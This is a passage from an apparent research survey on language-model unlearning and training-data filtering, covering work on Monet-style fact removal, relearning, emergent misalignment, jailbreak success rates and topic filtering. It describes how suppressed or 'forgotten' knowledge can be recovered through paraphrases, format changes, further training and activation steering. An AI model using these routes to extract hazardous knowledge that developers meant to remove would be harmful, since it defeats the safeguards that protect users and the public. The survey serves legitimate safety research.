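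Matching may also fail to carry over to new wordings. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, made them unlearn some of the facts, and compared them with models retrained without those facts. Some of the unlearned models seemed close enough to the retrained ones on the training wordings, but on paraphrases their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 lower than if they had never learned them. For a one-word answer, that would make the right word about 17 times as likely.

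One method they tested resembles oracle matching. It fine-tuned the model to reproduce the outputs it gave on the forgotten facts before it learned them. Like gradient ascent, it mostly suppressed the wordings it was trained on. When tested on paraphrases, between 77% and 87% of the models produced by methods of this kind failed a statistical test for leftover knowledge. If Datamodel Matching behaves the same way, a developer would need targets for many phrasings of a fact, including some that appear in none of the traced documents.

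Several methods for language models guess the missing target instead of predicting it from the training data. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) gives the forgotten token the probability it would have if every token were equally likely, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the target for "Paris" would be about 0.003%. On a benchmark of news articles, this balanced forgetting and retention better than the rival methods. But it assumes that a retrained model would do no better than chance at producing the answer. This may be reasonable for an arbitrary number in a single document, but it is clearly wrong for Monet's birthplace.

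*CiPO* (2026) describes a method for reasoning models in which the model writes its own replacement answer. The method aims to imitate a model that never encountered the knowledge, but it prompts for an answer with the facts changed. The model could then state confidently that Monet was born in Lyon, which a retrained model would have no basis for. *SoK* describes another approach, which makes a small model unlearn the material and adds the resulting change in its scores to a larger model's scores. This resembles reporting a datamodel's prediction without fine-tuning, except that the correction comes from another unlearned model and can carry over that model's errors.

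All these methods also need a forget set, and for text it can be hard to say what belongs in it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched part of a language model's training data for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Exact five-word matches covered 94% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. Across the collections they searched, lines from the song also appeared in a restaurant review, a news report and a Python file.

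Jha and colleagues then used BM25 to build forget sets for 50 songs and books at a time and unlearned these sets with SimNPO. On average over six models, the number of passages a model could reproduce fell by 21% for the target works and by 23% for works they wanted to leave alone. Using the target passages themselves as the forget set suppressed the target works almost completely, but it also suppressed many of the others. Datamodel Matching could in principle limit this damage, because it also sets targets for the retained examples. However, it would need reliable weights for the whole corpus, and Jha and colleagues describe computing these for trillions of tokens as an open challenge.

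## What unlearned models still know when asked or trained differently

Unlearning methods train a model on particular sentences or questions, and developers usually check the result with similar ones. A model can pass this check and still contain the fact it was trained to forget. Lizzo and Heck therefore distinguish forgetting on a fixed test from making the information inaccessible. Researchers have recovered "forgotten" facts by changing the question's format, asking for other facts that imply the missing one, or training the model a little more on other data.

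Suppose a model has learned to associate Monet with Paris. When someone asks where Monet was born, the model retrieves this association and turns it into the word "Paris". Training the model to make "Paris" less likely could satisfy the training objective either by weakening the association or by changing only the last step, for example by making the model output "I don't know" whenever a question begins with "Where was".

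There is some evidence for the second kind of change. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 unlearning methods and found that the models tended to retain the right answer in their middle layers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that a decoder reading a model's internal activations could still recover answers that NPO and SimNPO had suppressed in the model's output.

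### New wordings and formats

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) made two models unlearn facts about 200 well-known people. They then asked for the facts in four formats: an ordinary question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model had to spell character by character.

The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the right answer in Llama-3-8B. Refusal training teaches the model to answer "I don't know", and DPO teaches it to prefer a refusal to its original answer. Gradient ascent and NPO make ordinary text about the person less likely.

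| Method | Ordinary question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

Refusal training worked best on ordinary questions, which resemble its training examples, and had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions. These had four options, so random guessing would have reduced accuracy by about 65%.

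Gradient ascent and NPO worked fairly well when the model had to write out the answer, but much less well when it had to give the letter of a multiple-choice option. Unlearning can make "1947" less likely in text about Stephen King's birth without making the letter A less likely when option A is 1947.

Refusal training also suppressed facts the model was supposed to keep. On ordinary questions about other topics, it reduced the probability of the right answer by 48%, so the model seems to have learned partly to refuse that type of question.

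Ye and colleagues propose editing the model to treat one name as another, for example Stephen King's name as Donald Trump's. This worked better in all four formats on Llama, but it reduced the probability by only 25% on multiple choice. The edit changes how the model recognises the name, so it may well leave the facts about King in place.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, ran a similar test on claims from computer science, medical and retracted papers in Dolma, an open collection used to train OLMo models. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim and divided them into two sets. They used the first set to unlearn the claims, then tested the models on both. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning. NPO+RT combines NPO with training on a retain set.

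| Model and papers | Method | Questions used in unlearning | New questions | MMLU exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science | GradDiff | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 59 → 56 |
| OLMo, medical | GradDiff | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 | 59 → 57 |
| OLMo, retracted | GradDiff | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 59 → 59 |
| Llama, medical | GradDiff | 72 → 56 | 56 → 56 | 65 → 64 |
| Llama, medical | NPO+RT | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 65 → 47 |
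| Llama, retracted | NPO+RT | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

In these tests, GradDiff lowered accuracy by 16 to 43 points on the questions it used, but by at most about 6 points on new questions about the same claims. NPO+RT did lower Llama's accuracy on the new questions, but it also lowered the model's exam score by 14 to 17 points, so some of the drop in accuracy was probably due to general damage.

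In one exception, when Paul and colleagues used the second set of questions to unlearn the retracted claims in OLMo, accuracy on the first set also fell, from 88% to 55%. It is also hard to tell how much of the remaining accuracy comes from memory of the papers. The researchers checked for signs that OLMo had trained on the text, but a model that knows the field well may be able to judge a plausible claim without remembering the paper.

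### Training on some facts and testing others

New formats can only reveal knowledge that the model still expresses in some way. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for knowledge that might be hidden more deeply:

1. They chose facts that a model had learned in pretraining and that revealed little about one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events.
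2. They made the model unlearn all of them, written as plain text.
3. They trained the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts, written as multiple-choice questions.
4. They tested it on the remaining fifth.

The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the training in step 3 could hardly have taught the model the answers in step 4. If the model answers correctly, the information must still have been in its parameters.

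Deeb and Roger measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after this training by the original model's accuracy after the same training. With Llama 3 8B, the ratio was at least 88% for all three methods they tested (GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers) when unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The result held for the events, for MMLU exam questions and for a version of WMDP, a benchmark that uses questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

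The ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scored 62%, the ratio would be 89%. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, the unlearned model would have regained 82% of the original's advantage, which is still most of the knowledge.

As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so practice with the format and with other people's birthdays taught the model very little about the ones it hadn't seen.

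The researchers also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the birthdays from 98% to 35%, and then training on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

The results were different when the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning. RMU still left most of them recoverable, but the ratio was below 35% for GradDiff and random wrong answers. Guessing could explain most of that if the original model scored close to 100%. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that the many unlearning experiments using invented facts taught in fine-tuning, including those on TOFU, may make removal look easier than it would be for facts learned in pretraining.

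Low recovery doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different way. Failing to find the information in the model's activations doesn't prove that it's gone either. Deeb and Roger note that such searches do poorly on RMU models, even though people have extracted the information from those models. Their own test needs facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming.

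Researchers can also train an unlearned model on the forgotten facts again. Any model can learn facts this way, so relearning suggests leftover knowledge only if it is faster than in a model retrained from scratch without those facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training quickly recovered the facts. The paper's own method resisted relearning better than these, but not as well as retraining from scratch.

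### Shared sentence structure

Training an unlearned model on other data can bring a fact back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the sentence structure of that data usually mattered more than whether it covered the same topic as the fact.

The researchers first re-examined a benchmark that had seemed to support the topic explanation. Its datasets differed in size, so the models had received different amounts of further training. When the researchers trained each model for the same number of steps and recorded its best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In one test, training on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored about as much Harry Potter trivia as training on descriptions of the character.

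In the main experiment, the researchers made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then trained the model further on one of two sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the same authors. The other covered the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test.

Training on questions with the same structure consistently restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored none, even though their answers could contain the forgotten names. Questions with the same structure restored names after a few updates.

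The unlearning seems to have largely suppressed the wording around the names instead of the names themselves. TOFU's answers to these questions share phrasing such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured the loss on the phrasing and the names separately, and found that unlearning suppressed the phrasing more than the names, by a margin that grew as unlearning continued. Further training on similar sentences restored the phrasing, and the names then reappeared.

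This can't fully explain Deeb and Roger's result, because they used plain text for unlearning and then trained on multiple-choice questions. But their training and test questions had the same format, which may have contributed to the result.

### How paraphrases help and hinder unlearning

So far, paraphrases have mostly been an obstacle to removal, because a fact can survive in wordings that the trace missed. But Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that paraphrases can also make unlearning easier. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, giving each fact either in one description or in several paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts and measured how much other knowledge the models lost. In 44 of 48 comparisons, unlearning worked at least as well for facts learned from several paraphrases as for facts learned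 from one description.

Paraphrases raised the average score only slightly, by about 0.03. A score of 0.5 means that the model loses the target facts and other facts at the same rate, and higher scores are better.

Paraphrases can have both effects because deletion and unlearning work differently. After deletion, a retrained model can still learn the fact from a paraphrase left in the data. Unlearning changes a model that has already learned the fact, so its success depends on how far the change spreads from one wording to others.

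Learning a fact from paraphrases may help its unlearning spread to other wordings. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.68 in new wordings after learning from paraphrases, compared with 0.47 after learning from single descriptions. This suggests that the model had learned something common to many wordings, and that weakening it would affect all of them. The experiment didn't test this mechanism directly.

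An update that spreads in this way could suppress the model's knowledge of Monet's birthplace even if the trace missed most of the pages that state it. But the model would then no longer match one retrained without the traced pages.

Repetition can also make a fact harder to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. Some people had ten times as many biographies as others, in varied wordings. The researchers then used questions to unlearn details such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, scores on these questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography instead, it scored about 20 points higher for the people with more biographies. Refusal training left biography-completion scores at 98% or more for both groups.

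Krishnan and colleagues also found that more frequent facts were harder to unlearn in OLMo-7B, using real facts such as national capitals. The more frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rarer ones.

Varied wording may therefore help unlearning spread, while repeating a fact makes it harder to unlearn. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri used only three paraphrases per fact, and only in fine-tuning. Monet's birthplace appears very often and in many wordings, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

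The other content in the training text also matters. When Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri put several facts about a person into one paragraph and unlearned only some of them, most scores were close to 0.5, so the models lost the other facts at about the same rate as the ones being unlearned. Results improved when the researchers unlearned everything about a person, or when each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph. A biography of Monet or a chemistry textbook is more like the original paragraphs, with the facts mixed together.

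A developer can't change how a model originally learned a fact, but can paraphrase the forget set. In 15 of 16 comparisons on facts learned from separate sentences, unlearning with several new paraphrases was at least as effective as unlearning with one. For facts learned from paragraphs, the number of paraphrases made little difference.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite TOFU's questions with different sentence structures. Unlearning then suppressed the names about as much as it suppressed the shared phrasing, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the further training that had previously restored the names no longer restored them. The model also forgot the names in fewer steps, which reduced the damage to its other knowledge. Its answers about the remaining authors scored 0.41 out of 1 for matching the correct wording, which is still low but up from 0.10 without the paraphrases.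 Paraphrasing the forget set therefore makes suppression broader, but it doesn't show that the fact is gone.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if unlearning removes a fact in every wording, the model may still retain other facts that imply it. For example, someone could infer Monet's birthplace from the church where he was baptized and the city that church is in.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned if it no longer follows from what the model still knows. In their example, an invented woman named Camila Flores has a child, Wyatt Ross. If a model forgets this but still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, anyone who asks for those two facts can infer, under the paper's rules, that Wyatt is Camila's child.

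Researchers fine-tuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deriving one relationship from others. They then tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. There is often more than one set of facts whose removal would block every derivation of a relationship, so they measured how much of the closest such set each method had removed.

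Blocking every derivation of a target fact could mean removing more than ten facts. No method removed at least 80% of these necessary facts while preserving at least 80% of the others. Gradient ascent came closest, preserving 77% of the other facts on average in Llama-2-7B when it had removed at least 80% of the necessary ones. Losing 23% of the other facts is a large side effect of removing one, although gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other loss.

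Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to reduce this damage in much larger models, using facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that they have the same parents, so the researchers searched each model for chains of facts that supported a target fact. They then selected a minimum cut, the set of facts that breaks every chain they found with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for removing a fact is higher if the model is more confident of it.

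The table shows results for 100 targets with NPO and training on a retain set. The chain score is 0 if the supporting chains are as strong as before and 1 if unlearning has broken all of them. The other columns show how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

| What the model unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: chain score | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma4-31B: chain score | Gemma: nearby answers kept |
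|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Unlearning every supporting fact broke nearly all the chains but also changed many nearby answers. The minimum cut was a good compromise in Qwen and a weaker one in Gemma, where the search had found far fewer of the chains. The method also worked less well with more targets. Qwen's chain score, averaged over five unlearning methods, fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

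These scores come from multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts, so they don't directly show whether the model can still infer the target. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests this with questions that require several steps of reasoning. It finds that such questions can recover unlearned facts, sometimes more easily than direct questions do.

The facts that support hazardous knowledge may be ordinary chemistry or biology. The minimum cut keeps the supporting facts to which the model assigns high confidence, whether or not they are useful or safe.

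## Attribution compared with classifiers and random removal

Because unlearning often leaves a fact recoverable, a developer may prefer to delete documents and retrain. The developer could choose the documents by attribution, or use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out documents that look harmful. Attribution helps only if deleting the documents it ranks highest changes the retrained model more than deleting the same number chosen by a classifier or at random.

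Most tests comparing attribution with classifiers measure behaviour, such as toxic language or bad advice, so they are only indirect evidence about facts. A model can pick up a tone from documents that have little else in common, whereas it learns Monet's birthplace mainly from text about Monet. But the tests use many of the same ranking methods, and redundancy causes similar problems. Classifiers have generally done better when the harmful documents look different from the rest, and attribution has generally done better when they look similar.

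### Seven habits of a fine-tuned model

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that a model seemed to pick up in fine-tuning. They started from the mid-trained checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and instructions. To save compute, they trained only a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the fine-tuning dataset.

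They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, giving politically liberal answers, giving answers favourable to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples in four ways:

- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on the behaviour.
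- A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, scored how much an example resembled answers that strongly showed the behaviour.
- An activation method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on the example and on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- A judge, the language model Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it.

They deleted the top 10% or 25% of the examples, retrained the adapter, and tested each behaviour with 100 questions. For six of the seven behaviours, this generally worked little or no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the top 10% didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Removing the bold markers from the training examples didn't reduce the share of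 answers with bold text either.

Deleting the data the probe selected greatly reduced references to ethical frameworks, but this one success was misleading. The retrained model had hardly learned to act as an assistant, and it scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too.

Refusal was the exception, and the probe and the judge reduced it the most. An adapter that Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems refused no more often than the mid-trained model. When they added the top 25% of the refusal examples to its training data, it refused more often than the model trained without the top 10%. These examples therefore seem to teach refusal.

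Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a similar success. During a round of training on preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Retraining without the examples that a probe flagged significantly reduced this compliance.

### A test with known culprits

To check that their ranking methods worked, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on bad advice about one subject can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers about unrelated subjects. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

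| How the examples were chosen | Bad-advice examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Random deletion produced a fall almost three-quarters as large as EK-FAC's. With about 800 answers per model, the remaining gap of 1.8 percentage points is only about one standard error, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

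The judge did best because bad financial advice is easy to recognise. EK-FAC did much worse here, and saving compute would not have been a reason to choose it. In the main experiment, however, the judge needed more compute than any other method because it had to reread every example for each behaviour, while EK-FAC's slowest step is shared across behaviours. The probe needed much less compute than the judge.

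The activation method deleted fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but had a much larger effect. As in the tests of traced facts, finding more of the labelled documents doesn't guarantee a bigger change in the model.

The proportion of bad examples may also matter more than their number. Random deletion removed half of them but left the proportion the same, and misalignment fell by only a quarter. Ordinary conversations may counteract bad advice by giving the model examples of better answers. Facts are different, because text about other subjects doesn't contradict the fact that Monet was born in Paris.

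### Why most of the habits survived

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these habits through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples, so that no small group of examples accounts for them. Or the model may already have learned during mid-training to play an assistant with these habits, and fine-tuning on almost anything makes it take on that role.

Training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, produced most of the habits, which fits both explanations. Other evidence favours the second. The mid-training data included Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers that also supplied part of the fine-tuning dataset. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's answers with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. For some habits, the difference disappeared.

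They also repeated part of the experiment on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on that version, especially for the behavior of telling users that their feelings are valid. If the second explanation is right, the experiment has the same weakness as the fact-removal tests that change only the fine-tuning data.

The experiment's small scale is a serious limitation. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version of OLMo 3. Some differences between models may therefore reflect how well each had learned to give a usable answer. Full fine-tuning on the whole dataset might also teach habits that a small adapter can't learn.

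The judge's instructions may have made it worse at finding some examples. For the habit of validating feelings, its instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and compliance. Deleting the 50 or so examples that contain the phrase itself would be a useful extra test, though the result with bold text suggests that this might not work either.

### When every example is bad

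A classifier can easily separate bad advice from ordinary conversation. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by fine-tuning OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples that were all bad career advice. They asked whether some of these examples contributed more than others to emergent misalignment.

Researchers compared the attribution method EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. WildGuard correctly labelled every example harmful, so they ranked the examples by its confidence. For each deletion, they trained 12 models with different starting parameters and data orders, then scored ten answers to each of 44 questions.

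| Examples deleted (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

EK-FAC clearly detected something that WildGuard missed. Its scores were also informative across the whole ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it.

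One reason may be how they chose the query. They sampled the misaligned model's own answers and gave good and bad answers opposite signs, which cancelled out features common to both, such as being in English. Rosser and Lee don't describe contrasting good and bad answers for their EK-FAC scores, which may partly explain why those scores did so poorly.

But a fall from 45% to 40% leaves most of the behaviour in place. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced as much misalignment as training on all 5,900. A developer who deleted bad advice at random could therefore remove 95% of it and see no improvement. Attribution can find the worst examples in such a dataset, but the model can learn much the same behaviour from the rest, just as it can learn a fact from the remaining documents when many of them state it.

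Paulo and colleagues also tried a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard had a 99.98% chance of ranking a random bad example above a random good one, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. This time, deleting the examples WildGuard chose did change the misalignment rate. The paper describes the effect as equal to EK-FAC's in one sentence and smaller in the next, so the comparison is unclear. But WildGuard evidently works much better when the data also contains good advice.

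Why some examples were more influential is unclear. The more influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by a language model's ratings of such qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The influence rankings also depended on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, while those from different models were sometimes negatively correlated. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using its own.

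### Safe examples that look unsafe

*DATE-LM* includes a test in which a classifier and attribution each have an advantage. Fewer than 100 unsafe examples are mixed into 10,000 ordinary conversations, and each method must find them. A harder version adds about as many safe refusals of similar requests, and a developer would want to keep those refusals. A method scores 1 if it ranks every unsafe example above all the others.

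WildGuard's average score hardly changed when the refusals were added, falling from 0.827 to 0.817. LESS, which compares gradient directions, fell from 0.627 to 0.372 with Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts gave a nearly perfect 0.989 without the refusals but only 0.585 with them. The last two methods respond to similarities in subject and style, and a refusal to help with a crime resembles an answer that does help.

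The researchers then deleted the 30 examples each method ranked highest, using the version without added refusals, and retrained. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's answers received the worst possible safety score, for each of three sources of unsafe examples.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe examples kept | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| WildGuard's top 30 deleted | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
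| LESS's top 30 deleted | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS gave a lower rate than WildGuard on all three datasets, both here and in the two smaller models tested. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck, although WildGuard was usually better at finding unsafe examples. The individual numbers are much less reliable. On ToxicChat, for example, deleting 30 examples seemed to make the model safer than leaving out all 97 unsafe ones, probably because of chance differences between training runs. LESS's advantage might also disappear if the safe refusals were included, because LESS would then delete many of them.

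*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* describes a method intended to make such comparisons more precise. Moderation classifiers take a lot of compute to train and recognise only the categories of harm their developers defined in advance, whereas attribution can start from a few examples of whatever the developer wants to remove. Irrelevant words dilute the attribution scores, as they do in fact tracing, so the method aims to remove this noise from the representation before comparing texts. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also identifies noise as a weakness of parameter gradients and proposes using the model's internal representations and their gradients instead.

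### Deleting documents or penalising tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran their main test in pretraining, where documents are longer and often only a small part of each harmful one is harmful text. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text. They then used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their influence on toxic completions, deleted the highest-ranked ones and retrained from scratch.

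Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%. Some of that damage probably came from training on half as much text.

The document scores suffered from the same dilution, and common words such as "the" also contributed to them. Coalson and colleagues therefore made several changes:

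1. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones.
2. They gave priority to documents in which many tokens scored in the top 1%.
3. They selected those tokens and one neighbour on each side, up to 2% of all tokens.
4. They trained a new model to predict the other tokens as usual and to avoid predicting the selected ones.

The new training loss was:

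−Σ log p(other tokens) + λ · Σ log p(selected tokens)

If λ is 0, the model reads the selected tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. If λ is 1, training penalises the model for giving them a high probability.

Across four models with up to a billion parameters, penalising the tokens reduced the toxicity measures by factors of about 4 to 10. The table shows the effects of selection and penalty separately for Pythia-410M. Toxicity is the highest score among 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over prompts.

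| Treatment of the training text | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.57 | 20.8 |
| Documents with banned words replaced | 0.44 | 20.6 |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier replaced | 0.36 | 20.6 |
| Selected tokens ignored | 0.30 | 20.8 |
| Selected tokens penalised | 0.14 | 21.9 |

Ignoring 2% of the tokens worked slightly better than replacing whole documents that a classifier flagged, even though the same classifier measured toxicity in the final test. The classifier also chose the example completions for the influence scores, so both methods benefited from it. Training against the tokens with a penalty then halved the remaining toxicity, so the penalty contributed at least as much to the headline result as finding the tokens did.

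Matlin and colleagues argue in their position paper that document deletion failed because the unit that was scored didn't match the text that caused the toxicity. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because Coalson and colleagues also improved the scores. Deleting whole documents using the improved scores would show how much of the gain came from working with tokens.

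The method was also sensitive to its settings. In separate tests, selecting no neighbouring tokens gave a toxicity of 0.44, and selecting two on each side gave 0.48. A λ above 1 made training unstable. The larger models lost more of their general ability. Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to the small training set.

For a fact, the choice between removing whole documents or single words could matter just as much. A long biography may give Monet's birthplace in one sentence, and ignoring only the word "Paris" in that sentence would preserve the rest of the biography.

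Penalising the word would suppress the fact rather than remove it, and Coalson and colleagues found signs of this in their models. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts and subtracted multiples of it. The model trained with penalties then became toxic on almost every prompt, so it had apparently learned to suppress toxicity rather than failed to learn it. Someone with access to the parameters might similarly be able to reverse a penalty on a dangerous fact.

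### Choosing between attribution and a classifier

Attribution should have the greatest advantage when a small group of documents causes the behaviour and nothing in their wording identifies them. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* describes fine-tuning examples that look harmless but weaken a model's safety training. A classifier that reads only the text would probably miss these examples.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares a gradient-based filter with a language-model judge on Tulu 3, which contains little openly harmful text. Without filtering, attacks on Llama 3.2 1B succeeded 38% of the time. The judge lowered this to 35% by deleting 10% of the data, but deleting 20% raised it to 39% and deleting 40% raised it to 43%. Past 10%, the judge had probably run out of harmful examples and begun to delete ones that supported safety. The gradient-based filter kept lowering the success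 rate past that point, reaching 30.33% after deleting 20%. These are averages over only three training runs, and a developer would have to retrain several times to find the best amount to delete.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for methods that look for a harmful trait in a model's activations. These methods did better than influence functions when the harmful training examples resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. When the harmful examples were mathematics problems, simple versions of these methods sometimes failed to find them at all, and influence functions were more reliable.

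A classifier should do better when the harmful documents are numerous and recognisable, because success then depends on finding nearly all of them. It can also screen a corpus before anyone has trained a model on it, and developers can reuse its results for later models. The evidence on reusing influence scores is mixed. Paulo and colleagues found that the scores transferred only partly between models, while Coalson and colleagues got good results by scoring tokens with a small model and training a larger one. Scoring a billion tokens on one processor took 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M, compared with 145 hours for Llama 3.2 1B without the speed-ups. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this approach to beat a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute for the scores is included.

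Most statements of a fact are recognisable because they name Monet and Paris or describe them clearly enough for a language model to identify. Attribution is more likely to help with text that supports the fact without stating it, such as the record of Monet's baptism. A developer could first delete everything a classifier finds, then retrain, and use attribution only if the new model can still state the fact. Because the new model would not have been trained on the obvious sources, they could no longer obscure the contribution of the others. But this would take at least two full training runs, and attribution would still fail if the remaining evidence were spread thinly over thousands of documents.

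## Filtering a whole hazardous topic out of pretraining

A topic filter removes every document on a subject, regardless of which facts each one states. For example, a developer who wanted a model not to know Monet's birthplace would delete every page about French painting. This requires no tracing, and it also removes paraphrases and supporting documents, as long as they are recognisably about the topic. However, the model also loses everything else on those pages.

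In the most detailed public test, filtering kept models from learning much of the target material, and this effect survived further training far better than the effects of methods applied after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use the material when it was in the prompt. The test also used harmless material as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

### Building the filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from English web pages, and the last 50 billion also included many scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions.

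The filter has two stages:

1. A keyword list flags documents. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, extracted scientific terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that appeared often enough in those papers compared with general biology papers. The list flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A classifier reads the flagged documents. This is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to estimate how likely a document is to be on the topic. The filter deletes documents that score above a threshold.

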